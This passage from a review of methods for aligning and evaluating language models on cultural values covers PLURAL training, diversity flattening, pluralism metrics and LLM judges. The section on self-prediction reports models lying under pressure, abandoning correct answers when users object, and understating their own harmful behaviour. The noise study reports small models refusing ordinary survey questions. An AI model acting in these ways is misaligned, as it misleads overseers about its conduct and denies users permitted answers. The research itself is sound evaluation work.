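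Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of a Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions, including assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 7. They measured error as the average distance between the model's scores and the country's.

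Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The 27.7% is relative to the untuned model in the results section, although the abstract describes it as relative to "strong baselines". Telling the untuned model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Training on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier, helped moderately in India but not in Brazil. For two other base models, tested only on Brazil, PLURAL reduced the error by 6.7% and 6.0%.

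The errors were still large after training. The Indian model's error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, but the five countries' real profiles differ from one another by an average of only 0.494. The trained model was therefore further from India's real profile than two of these countries' profiles typically are from each other. Part of that distance may come from the measurement, since a 5 from the judging model might not mean the same as a 5 in the managers' survey.

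The five trained models also differed from one another by only 0.089 on average, about 18% of the real spread. If the Indian model is typical, a model trained for one of the other countries would have an error of at most about 1.03 for India, still around 21% lower than the untuned model's. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five models share. Testing each model against the other four countries' profiles would settle this.

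### The 176 human evaluators

People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers without knowing which model had produced each one, and judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Of the 176 evaluators, 104 compared PLURAL's answers with the untuned model's, and 72 compared them with answers from the model trained on Community Alignment.

| Estimated chance of choosing PLURAL's answer | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
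|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the untuned model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Against Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

Neither of the two Brazilian results clearly differed from chance, nor did the overall result against Community Alignment. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions. The evaluators were also young. Of the 143 from India and Brazil, 93 were under 30 and none were over 59, so the sample there left out the father's generation.

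"Typical" is a difficult standard as well, because a stereotype can seem more typical than most people's actual views. The evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but the paper doesn't use those responses, because the sample was too small to represent the countries.

### What the generating model adds

A survey answer gives a position without a situation or reasons, so the generating model has to supply both. In one PLURAL example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply tells the worker not to join, because strikers can lose their jobs, official complaints are safer and confrontation is stressful. The survey respondent behind this reply presumably rejected unofficial strikes, but may have done so for different reasons or might make an exception for dangerous workplaces.

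The model also changes the strength of opinions. Because it is prompted to take sides and avoid sounding neutral, it can express a mild preference as forcefully as a firm one. As a result, the data contain no preferred answers that present several positions.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether this process preserved the information in the survey. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from their survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the difference between their preferred and rejected replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The team also read 50 triplets and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. These results are good evidence about the direction of the values, but weaker evidence that the differences between countries come from the survey answers alone, because the model could also have used its existing associations with Japan or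 Brazil when it wrote the replies.

One useful control, for India, used the same process to generate comparisons from PersonaHub, a collection of invented characters, instead of from survey respondents. With about 5,000 comparisons each, PersonaHub reduced the error by 7.0% and PLURAL by 18.1%. The survey therefore adds a good deal, but more than a third of PLURAL's improvement was possible without it.

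The control changed the people and the topics along with the answers, so it can't isolate the effect of the answers. A stricter test would keep the respondents and questions but shuffle the answers between people from different countries. If training on the shuffled data still moved the model towards India, that part of the effect would have to come from something other than Indians' answers.

Converting responses faithfully also reproduces opinions that a developer may want to exclude. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains an argument for that position. A developer who adopted the earlier rule against assigning duties by sex would have to filter the data before training on it.

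### Diversity lost as alignment rises

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar compression in models trained directly on survey answers. They had six models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters answer 31 World Values Survey questions as particular people from 14 countries, given traits such as age, sex, class and education. They measured alignment by how close the model's answer was to the real person's, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, and diversity by how much the answers differed between people from different countries.

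Training on the answers of 20 other people per country raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. The other measures changed as follows, with ranges covering all six models and two versions of the training data:

| | Before training | After training | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 38.5–41.6% | 45.8–57.7% | 50.0% |
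| Different options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

After training, most of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer to a given question. This also happened when the training data excluded the United States and Australia, so those countries' answers can't have caused it. For one Nigerian persona, training reduced alignment, from 51.5 to 37.6 in the worst reported case.

The alignment score rewards some of this flattening. If 60% of people would tell the woman to stay, a model that always says "stay" matches 60% of them, while a model that says it 60% of the time at random matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), even though it has the right distribution. But the score doesn't explain all of it. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much", which scores worse than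 always answering "somewhat".

The human diversity score of 37.9 is also too high a standard for these models. People of the same age, sex, class and country still disagree, and a model that knows only those traits can't predict which of them will give which answer. Even a perfect predictor would score below 37.9 if it gave each person's most likely answer. But this doesn't explain the fall from about 20 or 30 to below 11, because the models distinguished between countries much more before training.

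The researchers suspect that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that responded most strongly to the questions before training were still among the strongest afterwards. They present this as an interpretation, not proof of a cause. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and offer no remedy. PLURAL's results suggest DPO may be worse, since it preserved 18% of the spread between countries, while supervised fine-tuning preserved 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

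### Training for the woman's question

None of these methods directly trains the model to set out the positions that people around the user consider defensible, as the earlier target statement requires. Training on PLURAL would teach it to take a side, and training on a survey distribution would teach it to take different sides at different times. A developer could instead use new survey data to choose the positions for each country, have people there write or check responses that present them, and train the model to prefer those responses to one-sided ones.

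Exaggeration would then do less harm, because a model that gives the balanced answer 99% of the time meets the target. Flattening would still be a risk, because the model could learn one list of positions and give it to users everywhere.

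## Checking whether the model meets the specification

A model that gives users everywhere the same list of positions could pass a careless test. Its answers would look balanced, and they would be balanced in a country whose people happen to hold those positions. To catch the fault, a developer has to test the particular behaviour the specification requires, using the people named in it.

### A test for each kind of pluralism

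For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani compare the views in the model's answer with the views that the reference group supports:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people in the woman's country support five positions: she should stay, she should go, her brother should share the care, she should ask for a later start, or her father should move with her. The model presents the first three and adds one that nobody there supports, that a court should decide. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. If the developer measured only coverage, the model could improve its score by listing as many positions as possible. The evaluator also has to merge paraphrases, so that "stay" and "don't leave him" count as one position.

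The other two tests need a measure of distance. A common one is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and people's share for each answer.

For steerable pluralism, the question is whether naming a perspective brings the model closer to the people who hold it:

movement = distance before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 60% of Catholics in her country would advise her to stay. The model advises staying half the time by default, but always advises it once she says she is Catholic. Its distance from Catholic opinion rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the movement is −0.3. A test that checked only whether the answer changed would have passed the model, even though it moved away from Catholic opinion. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the condition and including questions on which groups barely differ, where a faithful model's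 answers should barely change.

For distributional pluralism, the distance itself is the usual score, but it can hide a serious failure. The first model below follows an example from Wu and Bodhwani:

| | Stay | Share the care | Go | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models are 0.1 away, but Model 1 omits a view that one person in ten holds. The developer therefore needs a separate check for missing answers, with enough samples that a model is unlikely to fail by chance. A model that says "go" 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of never saying it in 20 samples, but less than a 1% chance in 44. The human shares are uncertain too. If they come from 100 respondents, even a model that matches the true shares will typically seem to be about 0.05 away.

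A small distance for the whole population can also hide errors that cancel out between groups. The earlier model that swapped the answers of religious people and everyone else would have a distance of 0.6 for each group, but zero for the whole population because the two groups are equally large.

### Whether people find their own view in the answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether an answer represented them. Each of the 1,208 participants, all in the United States, was given three of 60 contested questions, some of which were about family and religion. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten views that other participants had written. The researchers grouped people by their votes, much as Polis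 does, and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of that answer was at least 4.

Each of the eight models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints, and only 69% of viewpoints were represented in at least one of the eight answers. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the models scored below 0.524, the score a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Models therefore often failed to represent even the most common view well enough to satisfy the people who held it.

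The scores are fairly rough, because only about 60 people saw each question. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints, including one held by about 5% of participants, or three people. The average rating of three people can cross the threshold by luck much more easily than that of the roughly 37 people in the largest group. The score also measures coverage but not validity, so it doesn't directly penalize padding an answer with views that nobody holds.

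Coverage differs from neutrality. Telling the woman to "weigh up what matters to you" would offend nobody, but it wouldn't represent anyone's view either. Among seven models with both measures, those with higher coverage tended to seem less politically neutral to a different set of raters (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models this could easily be chance, but the distinction between coverage and neutrality doesn't depend on this result.

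Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a cheaper judge. It predicted participants' ratings, and the ranking of models by its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking. Each prediction used the participant's own view and their ratings of other answers to the same question, so a developer would still need participants for every new question. The researchers suggest using it to narrow down candidates before a human study.

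The way a user asks can also change coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that coverage fell once the user revealed a belief. If the woman mentions that good daughters stay, the model should still give her the whole range of views, because she hasn't asked for advice from that viewpoint. A developer should test the question with and without such a remark.

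An answer also has to do more than mention the right topics. In a study of book reviews, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), the best set-up touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models did considerably worse on whole perspectives. An answer to the woman could likewise mention duty, money and freedom without stating any position that somebody holds.

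### Placing models on the cultural map

Most early evaluations gave models a questionnaire instead. The best known, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five GPT models, the last of them released in May 2024. The models were told to answer as "an average human being", or something similar. On the map, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

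The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of the countries. For Jordan the distance fell to 0.36, a movement of 3.74 by the steering test above, but for Finland it rose to 2.43, a movement of −2.23. The same instruction can therefore help one group of users and harm another.

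A small distance can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portraits of different countries clustered near the middle of most dimensions. Countries with middling values will then look well represented even if the model doesn't distinguish between countries.

It is also unclear what the answers measure. A model told to be an average human being is predicting what most people would say, which may differ from the advice it would give the woman. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that answers to a values survey predict a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations.

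### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind these evaluations on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**Stability.** Answers shouldn't depend on details of format. The researchers took 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. In another test, models chose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons first changed their preferences a great deal on some of Hofstede's dimensions and hardly at all on others. (This is a less trivial change, since people may also judge differently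 when they have to explain themselves.)

**Extrapolation.** Evaluators often measure a few dimensions and draw conclusions about a whole culture. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This happened with the human data too, so the problem is with the dimensions rather than with language models. A developer can't test a model on individualism and assume its advice about ageing parents is right.

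The researchers tested steering by telling models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, Brazilians' answers would be closer to Japanese people's answers than those of a model told to answer as a Japanese person. The comparison may be harsh, though. If the human figures are national averages, they will be close together because individual differences cancel out, and a single Japanese respondent would also be far from Japan's average.

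Khan and colleagues also showed how much a conclusion can depend on one response option. Earlier work had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options without a midpoint. When they included a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This resembles the earlier problem of annotators who can't answer "don't know". But the forced choices may matter if someone uses the model for decisions in which it can't abstain.

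### Noise, signal and the choice of denominator

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map study with 12 models and tried to measure how much of each answer was noise. They asked the ten questions with 30 different instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and also repeated a single instruction ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across instructions) / spread between models

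Three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because a model refused to answer. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, meaning more noise than signal.

That percentage depends on how one combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose the spread is 0.3 across repeats, 0.5 across instructions and 0.6 between models. Adding the first two gives a ratio of (0.3 + 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.33, so the pair fails. If the two sources are independent, one usually takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.09 + 0.25) / 0.6 = 0.97, so the same pair passes. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative but choose addition as an upper bound on the noise. The two methods differ by at most a factor of √2, so a pair with an added ratio above 1.41 fails under both. At least 14 pairs (12%) have added ratios above 2 and therefore fail either way. The true noise may also be higher for the commercial models,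 because the researchers couldn't fully measure their variation across repeats.

A larger problem is that the "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and even slight noise would produce a failure. The spread between countries seems the better comparison for judging whether a model resembles Jordan or Finland. If that spread were 1.5 in the example, the added ratio would be 0.53.

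Tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from the countries in the earlier study, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Nine of the 12 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, exceeded the threshold on one question out of ten, compared with six for GPT-4o. The 42% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current commercial models, though the test is worth repeating on them.

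Every model that could be placed on the map was in the self-expressive half, including those developed in China, and this result held up well. Two models couldn't be placed because Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about abortion and homosexuality, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. These questions are among those that best separate cultures, so safety training can make a model harder to measure where the measurement matters most. Leaving out the refusals or rewording the questions also affects the results. When the researchers asked about the "role" of God instead of God's importance, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

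### Which metric the evaluator picks

The test method can reverse the result, even with the same model and questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and varied how they answered. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022 if its answers were sampled with some randomness, but 0.188 if it always chose the most likely next word. The first figure is within the range of differences between Western countries, 0.009 to 0.024. The second is more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran, 0.069.

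Libovický also checked whether a model's answers are linked in the way people's are. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the set-up that best matched Americans' average answers, the links between answers differed from the human pattern by 1.62, while the differences between any two countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. This is a serious fault in a model that stands in for survey respondents. It matters less for the woman's question, where the model has to describe several people's views and doesn't need a consistent set of its own.

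### Stated values and behaviour

Doubts about questionnaires have led researchers to study what models choose in concrete situations, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they selected and found poor agreement, with the level of agreement varying by value, culture and topic.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the woman's case in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, including posts about family and careers, and had two language models write possible actions that each expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models then answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and chose among the actions. The correlation between a model's value profile from the questionnaire and the one from its choices averaged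 only 0.32.

For 47 Americans who did the same tasks, the figure was 0.41. People therefore show the gap too, and part of it probably comes from comparing two different instruments. A person can care about tradition in general and still reject the "traditional" action that a language model has written for a dispute with a landlord. Models' choices were steadier than their questionnaire scores. Rewording the instructions changed the choices by 2.5% on average and the scores by 9.3%.

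The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more for every pair, whether the developers were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because each person answered about 107 scenarios and most models answered all of them, so the human profiles are noisier. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 people. A model can match the average American and still leave out most of the disagreement among Americans, although Huang and colleagues describe the result as matching human decisions with remarkable fidelity.

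Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give developers strong reasons not to save effort by asking the model how it would behave. They tested 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They also had each model predict how often it would do these things in different situations.

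| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own report, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own report, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

Models seem to have some information about how AI systems behave, but little about themselves. They also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with what they predicted for AI agents in general. The three frontier models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. None of the nine evaluations concerns cultural values, so the figures don't apply directly here. Still, a model's assurance that it would set out every position for the woman is weak evidence that it will, especially after she objects.

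### Language models as judges of a specification

Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often give the job to another model. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) have models judge one another's answers against a written constitution, with precautions that would improve most evaluations. Each judge compares two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the models that write the answers never see the criteria. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the researchers record a tie.

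The way the judgements are combined is more doubtful for cultural questions. A judge's opinion counts for more if the other judges rate its own answers highly. If most models share a secular, self-expressive outlook, judges with that outlook will carry more weight. Chang and colleagues report that the results agree closely with human judgements. But when they had one model judge kindness while playing 20 historical figures, its readings of the same constitution ranged from secular to sacred. A judging model could read "respects the father" in a way that few people in the woman's country would recognise.

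### An evaluation for the woman's question

The earlier target statement requires the model to set out every position that at least 10% of people in the user's country consider defensible, to recommend one only if asked, and never to assign a duty because of someone's sex. A developer could check this in the following steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the questions, measures and pass marks. Khan and colleagues recommend this because evaluators otherwise have so many ways to reach the conclusion they want.
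2. Write new versions of the question that played no part in training. Some should be friendly and some curt, some should reveal what the woman believes, and some should come from a son. They should be in the languages people there actually use.
3. Collect several answers to each version with the settings that ordinary users get. Continue some of the conversations with an objection from the user.
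4. Recruit judges from the community who didn't supply the training data. They should include members of religious minorities and people of the father's age, whom PLURAL's evaluators in India and Brazil did not.
5. Have the judges write down their own view, then rate answers in random order without knowing where each came from. They say how well each answer represents their view, and whether people around them would consider each position in it defensible. This gives both coverage and validity.
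6. Ask some judges to rate the same answers again two weeks later.

The judges should see answers from the trained model, the original model and a local writer, all of similar length and format, so that polish affects the ratings less. They should also see the answer that the trained model gives to users in a different country, with any place names removed. Suppose the average results are:

| Source of the answer | Coverage | Validity |
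|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Trained model, for this country | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Trained model, for another country | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Local writer | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If training has improved the model's answers for one country, but the answers it gives for another country fit the first country's specification just as well, then either the two countries support the same positions or the model has learned one list of positions for everyone. The developer can check the survey data to see whether the two countries support the same positions.

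If only 10% of people hold a position, the developer needs about 300 judges to hear from 30 who hold it. At the $13 an hour that Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid, paying them for 20 minutes each would cost $1,300 per country, before recruitment fees. For smaller groups, such as a religious minority, the developer would need to recruit extra judges or state how uncertain the results are.

The rule about sex needs a different check, because a good average doesn't make up for a violation. The developer should compare the answers to daughters and sons and have people read every answer that seems to assign a duty. Even if 300 answers contain no violation, the true rate could be about 1%, which would affect many users of a popular model.

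When a position is missing from the model's answers, the developer should first check whether the survey included people who hold it. If it didn't, more training on the same data won't add the position.
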